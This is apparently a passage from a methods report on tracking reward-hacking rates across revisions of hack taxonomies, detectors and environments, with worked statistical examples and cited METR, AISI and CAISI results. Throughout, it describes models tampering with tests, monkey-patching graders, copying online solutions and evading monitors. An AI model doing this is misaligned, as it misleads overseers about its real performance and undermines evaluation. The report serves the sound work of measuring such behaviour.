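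*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) shows how much the reason for a change can matter. Its final labels, "semantic-v2-final", cover 147 items. Of the 13 changes recorded in the last check, three were substantive corrections, one repaired the format, and nine corrected the recorded origin of labels. A fresh annotator had redone those labels because an indexing error had shown the first annotator material meant to stay hidden. Without these notes, someone comparing the files from before and after the check could easily overestimate how often the reviewers had changed their minds. The record also keeps six earlier decisions that overrode a label.

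Renaming a category is the simplest case. *Annotrace* (2026), a tool for labelling the steps of agent runs, keeps the answers given under an old name and marks them. That is enough when only the name has changed, but not when the definition has changed too.

### A crosswalk from version 1 to version 2

A crosswalk is a table that shows how each category in one version maps to categories in another. In the invented example below, version 2 splits "test tampering" into edited test files and monkey-patched evaluators. It also merges two categories for fetching solutions online and adds a new category.

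| Relation | Version 1 | Version 2 | Converting old labels to new | Converting new labels to old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | H-01 Hard-coded test cases | H-01 Hard-coded test cases | Automatic | Automatic |
| Split | H-02 Test tampering | H-06 Edited test files; H-07 Monkey-patched evaluator; H-08 Other test tampering | Read the episode again | Automatic |
| Merged | H-03 Web search for a solution; H-04 Network call for a solution | H-09 Solution copied from the web | Automatic | Read the episode again |
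| New | None | H-10 Information extracted through an evaluation channel | Read "other" and the nearest categories again | Read the episode again |

The last two columns differ because a program can discard detail but can't restore it. Under version 1, any edit to a test file counted as test tampering, and that label alone doesn't show what the model edited or replaced. For readers who need one long series, a program can convert the newer labels back to the broader old category without anyone rereading an episode.

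This works only if the new categories together cover everything the old one did, which is why H-08 exists. For example, Baker and colleagues reported altered libraries, which are neither edited test files nor monkey-patched evaluators. Without H-08, such episodes would go to "other" in version 2, and the converted series would show a drop in test tampering that never happened.

Suppose version 1 assigned one label to each of 120 hacks: 50 hard-coded test cases, 40 cases of test tampering, 12 web searches, 6 network calls and 12 labelled "other". Software can convert the labels for 68 of them, the 50 hard-coded test cases and the 18 web searches and network calls that now belong to H-09 (copied solutions). People have to read the remaining 52, which takes about nine hours at ten minutes each. They should also check the 18 hacks in H-09 for any that belong under H-10.

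Suppose that 24 of the 40 test-tampering episodes involve only edited test files, 11 involve only a monkey-patched evaluator, 3 involve both, and 2 involve an altered library. If version 2 allows several labels per episode, H-06 (edited test files) has 27 episodes, H-07 (monkey-patched evaluator) has 14, and H-08 (altered library) has 2. That makes 43 labels on 40 episodes, so anyone who converts back to version 1 has to count episodes, not labels. Merging two categories can cause the same double counting if the old codebook allowed an episode to have both labels.

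Stored evidence can speed up rereading the episodes but can't replace it. If the record lists a changed test file, software can suggest H-06. But the first coder may have stopped after finding one piece of evidence, since that was enough for "test tampering". Software that relied on the stored evidence could therefore miss the monkey-patching in the three mixed episodes and report 11 cases under H-07 instead of 14. When there are too many episodes to reread, coders can at least use a bridge sample to estimate how the old category divides.

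ATT&CK's users had to make the same distinction in 2026. Elastic tells them to point rules for the old technique T1562 and two of its subdivisions to T1685, and this merger needs no judgement. They have to decide whether each rule mapped to Defense Evasion as a whole covers behaviour that avoids detection or behaviour that disables a defence, and some of these rules belong under another tactic.

When version 3 arrives, the maintainer should convert the original version 1 labels instead of the converted version 2 labels. If version 3 separates web searches from network calls again, only the original labels will contain that distinction, because the conversion to version 2 removed it.

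### What RH-Detect's mapping lost

Mapping between different teams' taxonomies is harder than mapping between versions of the same codebook. Quan and colleagues mapped eleven datasets with 92,761 rows to six categories: style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. They publish their mapping rules, so readers can check how particular labels were reassigned.

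| Source label | Where it went | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE's 54 subcategories | Four subcategories, in evaluation gaming and environment exploitation | Most of the detail about technique disappeared |
| Several labels on one run in MALT, METR's collection of agent runs | One label, chosen by a fixed order that starts with sabotage | The other labels disappeared |
| "Ignores task instructions" in MALT | Evaluation gaming, as test modification | The new label is more specific than the old one |
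| A rewritten test file in Countdown-Code, an arithmetic game | Reward tampering | Test modification in TRACE went to evaluation gaming instead |
| "Deceptive-rationalization" in Terminal Wrench | Deception | A label for how the model presented a hack became a category alongside techniques |

The row for "ignores task instructions" is the most troubling, because a model can ignore instructions without modifying a test. Lost detail only makes a count less informative, but with this row, the count of test modification may include episodes in which no model modified a test. Someone who saw only the new label would have no reason to suspect this.

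The fourth row affects how to interpret the benchmark's results. Four of the detectors classified 98% to 100% of the reward-tampering examples correctly, compared with 79% to 92% for evaluation gaming. But all 334 reward-tampering examples in that test came from Countdown-Code, so the high scores don't show that detectors can recognise grader tampering outside that one simple environment.

The researchers also excluded failed attempts from the yes-or-no comparison. They kept 41 unsuccessful attempts from a dataset called CheatBench but counted them as neither hacks nor honest episodes, and did the same with 1,441 unrewarded runs from Terminal Wrench. A team whose codebook counts failed attempts as hacks would have to add them back.

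The six categories are probably enough for their main purpose, which was to compare yes-or-no detectors. Each record also includes the episode's source, how its label was checked and, where one existed, a written description of the hack. A maintainer who wants to use these episodes with a different codebook should map the labels directly from the original datasets, because the six categories no longer record whether a model edited a file or replaced part of a running grader.

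## Comparing rates across versions

A crosswalk shows which categories a revision affects, but not how much their counts change. Suppose a developer reports grader manipulation in 4% of one model's episodes, then makes a breaking revision to the taxonomy and reports it in 6% of the next model's episodes. The new codebook could account for all, some or none of that rise.

### Four causes of a changed rate

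A rate can change because the model behaves differently or because the environments, the codebook or the detector changed. To measure the effect of one, a maintainer has to hold the other three constant.

| Possible cause | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Codebook | Code the same episodes under both versions |
| Detector | Run the old and new detectors on the same episodes |
| Environments | Run one model in the old and new environments |
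| Model | Run both models in the same environments, with one codebook and one detector |

A change in the mix of test environments is easy to overlook, but it can change the overall hack rate even when the model stays the same. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 hacked in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench and 0.7% of runs on HCAST. If RE-Bench supplied 10% of a developer's test runs one year and 20% the next, with HCAST supplying the rest, the overall rate would rise from 3.7% to 6.6%. A developer can correct for this by giving each environment a fixed weight, as statisticians do with age groups to compare death rates when a population ages. Even a reworded task may count as a new environment, since METR believes that the exact wording of instructions can influence how often models cheat.

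The detector can have an even larger effect. Kezendirane gave a small monitor the same 14 exploits and 35 honest failures under two prompts. With one prompt, the monitor flagged 4 exploits and no honest failures. With the other, it flagged 13 exploits and 20 honest failures. The share of episodes flagged rose from 8% to 67%, although the true share of exploits was 29% both times.

### Three ways to reconnect a series

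When the codebook has changed, a maintainer can recode the archive, code a bridge sample (a set of episodes coded under both versions), or report rates only at a level of the taxonomy that both versions share. The table assumes an archive of 20,000 episodes that take ten minutes each to read.

| Remedy | Cost | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recode the archive | About 3,300 hours of reading | Little, if the logs are complete |
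| Code a bridge sample of 500 | About 83 hours, plus time to apply the second version | Old totals become estimates, and old episodes outside the sample keep their old labels |
| Report at a shared level | Almost nothing, because software converts the labels | The detail that the new version added |

A model judge could recode the whole archive for less than $700 at the price Cemri and colleagues paid. That is cheap enough to do routinely, but the judge's errors become part of the historical series, so people still need to code a sample.

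Reporting at a shared level works well for splits and mergers, but not if the revision changed what counts as a hack, because the two versions then have different totals even at the broadest level.

A bridge sample is the best choice for most breaking releases. Recoding everything makes sense when the archive is small, or when someone needs correct labels for individual episodes, for example to filter training data.

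The same coders should apply both versions of the codebook to the bridge sample. If the old labels come from last year's coders, a difference in standards between the two groups will look like an effect of the new codebook. Half the coders can start with the old version and half with the new one, so that the order doesn't favour either.

### Comparability ratios in death statistics

US statisticians have used bridge samples for decades. They code causes of death with the International Classification of Diseases, and replaced its ninth revision (ICD-9) with the tenth (ICD-10) for deaths from 1999 onwards. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect using 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, each coded under both revisions. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

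comparability ratio = deaths under the new revision / deaths under the old revision

The sample had 72,371 deaths from influenza and pneumonia under ICD-9 but only 50,526 under ICD-10, a ratio of 0.698. A death certificate often lists several conditions, and coding rules determine which one counts as the underlying cause. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did, including some heart diseases and cancers, which moved many of these deaths to other causes.

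Published deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 30.7%. But multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 64,144, so the like-for-like drop was only 0.7%. Someone who didn't know about the revision might have attributed the whole published drop to a vaccine or a mild winter.

A ratio close to 1 can hide a lot of movement between categories. The ratio for cancer was 1.007, but many deaths moved from pneumonia to cancer while others moved from cancer to HIV. A maintainer should therefore publish the number of episodes that moved into and out of each category along with the ratio.

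The confidence interval covers only chance variation. For Alzheimer's disease, Anderson and colleagues' preliminary ratio was 1.554, with a 95% interval of 1.540 to 1.568. The final ratio, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's page *Comparability ratio*, is 1.581, which is outside that interval. The preliminary sample was not random, because it left out most of the records that the coding software rejected. A maintainer who leaves hard-to-code episodes out of a bridge sample risks a similar bias.

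Other features of the mortality study may not carry over to reward hacks. The study used nearly two million records, and software did most of the coding, while a bridge sample of hacks may have only a few hundred episodes that people have to read. The mix of causes of death also tends to change gradually, whereas a new model can change the mix of exploits suddenly.

### A worked example

Suppose version 1 of a codebook counts grader manipulation only when the model changes a file. Version 2 adds changes made in memory and excludes cases where the model deletes the test files after passing honestly. The developer draws 500 archived episodes at random from the environments where this kind of hack is most common, and coders apply both versions to each one.

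| | Positive under version 2 | Negative under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive under version 1 | 76 | 4 |
| Negative under version 1 | 24 | 396 |

Version 1 counts 80 episodes and version 2 counts 100, so the ratio of version 2 to version 1 is 1.25. Its uncertainty depends on the 28 episodes that only one version counts. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(28 / (80 × 100)), or about 0.059, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.11 to 1.40 for the ratio.

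Across all environments, the old model's published rate under version 1 was 4% (160 of 4,000 episodes). Multiplying that rate by the ratio of 1.25 gives about 5% under version 2. If a new model scores 6% under version 2 (240 of 4,000), half of the apparent two-point rise comes from the new definition. Given the interval for the ratio, that share could be from about a fifth to four fifths.

The other half of the rise may not be real either. After accounting for sampling error in both published rates, the remaining one-point difference has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 2.2 points, so the data are consistent with no change in the model's behaviour.

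How the developer chose the 500 episodes also matters. A random sample from the whole archive would have contained only about 20 positives under version 1. With the same proportions, the interval would have been 0.99 to 1.58, too wide to show that the revision had any effect. Sampling from hack-prone environments gives a tighter interval, but that interval applies to the whole archive only if the revision has the same relative effect in the other environments.

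A sample that includes every old positive but only some of the old negatives needs weights. Suppose coders take all 160 old positives and 340 of the 3,840 old negatives, and find that 152 of the positives and 10 of the negatives count under version 2. Each sampled negative represents about 11.3 episodes in the archive, so the 10 represent about 113, and the correct ratio is (152 + 113)/160, or about 1.66. Without weights, the ratio would be 162/160, or 1.01.

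### When the new model uses different exploits

A comparability ratio depends on the mix of cases in the bridge sample and can be badly wrong for a different mix. Anderson and colleagues found this with Alzheimer's disease, which in ICD-10 includes nearly all deaths that ICD-9 put under presenile dementia. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths coded to presenile dementia under ICD-9 rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while those coded to Alzheimer's rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. The ratio for 1998 was therefore probably at least 1.69 instead of 1.55, and Anderson and colleagues thought it could reach 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999.

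With reward hacks, the change can be larger. Suppose only 80 of the new model's 240 hacks would have counted under version 1, because this model mostly alters the grader in memory. Its rate under version 1 would be 2%, but dividing its 6% rate by the old model's ratio of 1.25 would give 4.8%, more than twice the correct figure.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 4% | 2% |
| Version 2 | about 5% | 6% |

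The rate of grader manipulation has halved under one definition and risen slightly under the other. Both results are correct, because the new model edits files less often and alters memory more often. Readers can see this only if the developer codes a sample from each model under both definitions and publishes all four rates.

For the same reason, the CDC warns against applying its overall ratios to particular age groups, races or sexes, which may have different mixes of causes. Likewise, a maintainer shouldn't apply an overall ratio to a single environment or developer without checking it there. If the old codebook counted no cases of an exploit, there is no ratio to calculate, so the series for that exploit has to start with the new version unless someone searches the archive.

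### Correcting for the judge's errors

So far the example assumes that people confirmed every hack. If a model judge produced the rates by itself, the maintainer also has to correct for its mistakes. Two figures describe these mistakes. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of real hacks the judge flags, and specificity is the share of other episodes it leaves unflagged.

The flagged episodes are a mixture of real hacks and false alarms:

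observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of the new model's episodes and has a specificity of 98%. If its sensitivity is 80%, the true rate is 0.04/0.78, or 5.1%. If its sensitivity is 50%, as it may be for an unfamiliar exploit, the true rate is 0.04/0.48, or 8.3%.

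The old rate needs the same correction before the comparability ratio is applied. With 80% sensitivity, an observed 4% implies a true rate of 2.6%, which becomes 3.2% under version 2. The fair comparison is then between 3.2% and either 5.1% or 8.3%, depending on how well the judge detects the new model's hacks.

Correcting one model's hack rate with the judge's sensitivity on another model can reverse a trend. Suppose the true rate rises from 6% to 8%, but the judge catches 80% of the old model's hacks and only 50% of the new model's. With 98% specificity for both, it flags 6.7% of the old model's episodes and 5.8% of the new model's. If the maintainer assumes 80% sensitivity for both, the corrected rates are 6.0% and 4.9%, so the rate appears to fall.

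Lee and colleagues argue that the correction stays valid when the set of cases changes, but this requires the judge's error rates to depend only on whether a case is truly positive. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the error rates also depend on the model being evaluated. In one of the two subjects, using a shared correction put two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model before relying on a shared correction.

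Reward hacks seem to need this precaution. Bercovich and colleagues measured how well a judge separated hacks from honest episodes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the logs left out the agents' commentary, hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro were the hardest to detect, with a score of 0.88, and hacks by GPT-5.4 were the easiest. Rewriting the commentary to remove open mentions of hacking made the most difference for exploits that closely resemble legitimate work.

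### How many labels the correction needs

A corrected rate can be much less certain than it looks. Suppose the judge's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 98% were measured on 50 hacks and 200 honest episodes labelled by people. Under the interval formula that Lee et al. recommend, the corrected rate of 5.1% would have an interval of roughly 2% to 8%, even with 4,000 test episodes.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the honest episodes. Labelling 2,000 of them instead of 200 would narrow the interval to roughly 4% to 7%, while labelling 500 hacks instead of 50 would hardly change it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) explains why, using the case of content moderation. When violations are rare, there are so many innocent items that even a small false-alarm rate produces a large error.

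Having people check every flagged episode usually takes less work. In the example, the judge flags 240 of 4,000 episodes, which take 40 hours to read. If people confirm 164 of them, the confirmed rate is 4.1%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives 5.1% again. False alarms no longer affect the result, but errors in the estimate of sensitivity still do.

The formula also gives a negative corrected rate when the observed rate is below the judge's false alarm rate, which is 2% at 98% specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to estimate how often reviewers made similar points, set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. For a rare exploit, a zero would only mean that the judge flagged it no more often than expected from false alarms alone.

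A judge that flags nothing is a worse problem, because the formula has no signal to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in a judge of AI agents that handle transactions, and estimates that the judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect it should have found. A report of no hacking by a new model is therefore weak evidence unless the judge has caught that model's hacks before.

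These corrections may leave no clear trend to report. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected each side of a comparison separately and accounted for uncertainty about the scorer's errors. The interval for the difference included zero, so the paper concluded that the correction could not support a headline claim. A developer in that position should publish the interval and say that the direction of the change is unknown.

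### Searching old logs for a newly named exploit

When a codebook gains an entry for a new exploit, the count for older models is unknown, not zero, because they may have used the exploit before anybody had a name for it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search its past evaluation transcripts for cheating. On the 40 tasks of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 solving a task with an answer from the internet, one case for o3, and none for the other models tested. CAISI had run the models different numbers of times, so these counts don't show which model did this most often.

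A search for cases of a new entry should start from the evidence that the entry's definition requires. If the definition requires a request to a particular kind of website, a text search of the logs is fast and takes little compute, but it will miss variants that look different. A model judge can look for those variants, and people can then confirm what it finds. Before trusting an empty result, the maintainer should check that the search finds known cases and read some of the episodes it did not flag.

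A small random sample of logs will often miss a rare exploit. If one episode in 1,000 contains the exploit, a random sample of 200 episodes has an 82% chance of missing it. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating, and suggests that evaluators describe their review methods when they report results.

An empty search may also mean that the older model had no opportunity to use the exploit. A model without internet access cannot download a solution, for example, so the maintainer should leave episodes without access out of the rate or report them separately.

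None of this is possible if the developer has deleted the logs. Scores and old labels alone don't show whether an episode contained an exploit that the old codebook didn't describe. Rerunning the old model could replace the missing episodes if the developer still has the model and the original environment.

Partial deletion can be more misleading than complete deletion. Many teams might keep only flagged episodes to save space. In the worked example, that would leave the 80 episodes that were positive under version 1 and remove the 24 that count only under version 2. The ratio would then be 76/80, or 0.95, so the revision would seem to have narrowed the category when it had widened it.

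A developer who can't store everything should keep complete logs for a random sample of each model's episodes, including those with no apparent hack. The logs should include the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, because judges miss more hacks when they see only the actions. At a rate of 4%, 2,000 episodes per model would yield about 80 positives, enough for a ratio about as precise as the one in the example.

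### METR's three figures for one model

Changing what counts as a hack can also change a capability score. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differ only in how METR treated runs with detected cheating, which it normally counts as failures.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
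| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rank depends on which rule is used. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest figure is at least 24 times that and outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Each rule is open to a reasonable objection. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and it would also raise the estimate if models cheat more often on tasks they can't solve.

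Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible standard rule, because the score then reflects only tasks the model completed legitimately. METR also used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art.

Under that standard rule, revising the codebook can lower a model's time horizon even when the model's runs haven't changed. If version 2 includes an exploit that version 1 missed, some runs previously scored as successes become failures. Anyone comparing time horizons across a revision should therefore rescore the older models' runs under the new version and publish the scoring rule beside each figure.

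### Why AISI's rates measure something else

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published rates of attempted cheating for five models. In its tasks, a model must find a flag by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's page shows the rates only in a chart, but The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists them.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
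|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates can't be combined with METR's results in one series because AISI and METR define cheating differently. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule in order to take a shortcut. METR's definition covers behaviour that improves the model's performance by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task disallows. A model that attacks an out-of-scope server and gains nothing has attempted to cheat under AISI's definition, but its behaviour doesn't clearly meet METR's.

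The tasks, detectors and surrounding software differ too. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, but its post gives no rate. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.4 had a higher rate than Sol. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, but comparing them properly would require coding the same episodes under both definitions.

Small differences are unreliable even within AISI's table. If each model had about 475 runs, chance could produce a gap of around four percentage points between two of the OpenAI models, so their order is uncertain. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating.

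AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. But the rates are lower bounds only if missed attempts outnumber false alarms. If a monitor with 95% specificity and 80% sensitivity flagged 7.8% of runs, the true rate would be 3.7%. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how many cheating attempts it misses, but does not give either error rate in its text. Publishing both for each model would let readers correct the figures.

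The kinds of cheating also varied between developers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Anthropic's models bypassed restrictions on their test environment. If AISI later changed its rule on internet searches, OpenAI's rates would probably change more than Anthropic's. AISI would then need a separate bridge sample for each developer, and preferably for each model.

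### A template for reporting a trend

A report that compares rates across a revision should include the lines below. The examples continue the invented case and assume that a model judge screened both models' episodes before people confirmed the hacks.

| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | Grader manipulation rose from about 5% to 6% under version 2, but the rise could be due to chance. Under version 1 it fell from 4% to about 2%. |
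| Published rates | Old model, version 1: 160 of 4,000 (4.0%). New model, version 2: 240 of 4,000 (6.0%). |
| Change in the codebook | Version 2 adds changes made in memory and excludes test files deleted after an honest pass. |
| Bridge sample, old model | Of 500 episodes, 76 were positive under both versions, 4 under version 1 only, 24 under version 2 only and 396 under neither. Ratio 1.25 (1.11 to 1.40). |
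| Bridge sample, new model | About one in three of its hacks also counts under version 1. |
| Adjusted comparison | Old model under version 2: 5.0% (4.1% to 6.1%). Difference from the new model: 1.0 point (−0.2 to 2.2). |
| Environments | The same 200 tasks with equal weights. Neither the instructions nor the tools changed. |
| Detector | The same judge and prompt for both models. It caught 40 of 50 known hacks by the old model and 39 of 50 by the new one. People checked every flag, so both rates probably miss about a fifth of hacks. |
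| Scoring | Failed attempts count as hacks. Capability scores treat hacked runs as failures, with the alternative scores in an appendix. |
| Missing data | Complete logs for the new model. A random 5% of the old model's logs are missing. |

If there is room for only one comparison, the developer should use the two rates under the new version and give the interval for their difference. A chart should break the line at the revision and show the old model's adjusted rate as a separate point. If the line joined 4% to 6%, most readers would assume that both figures measure the same thing.
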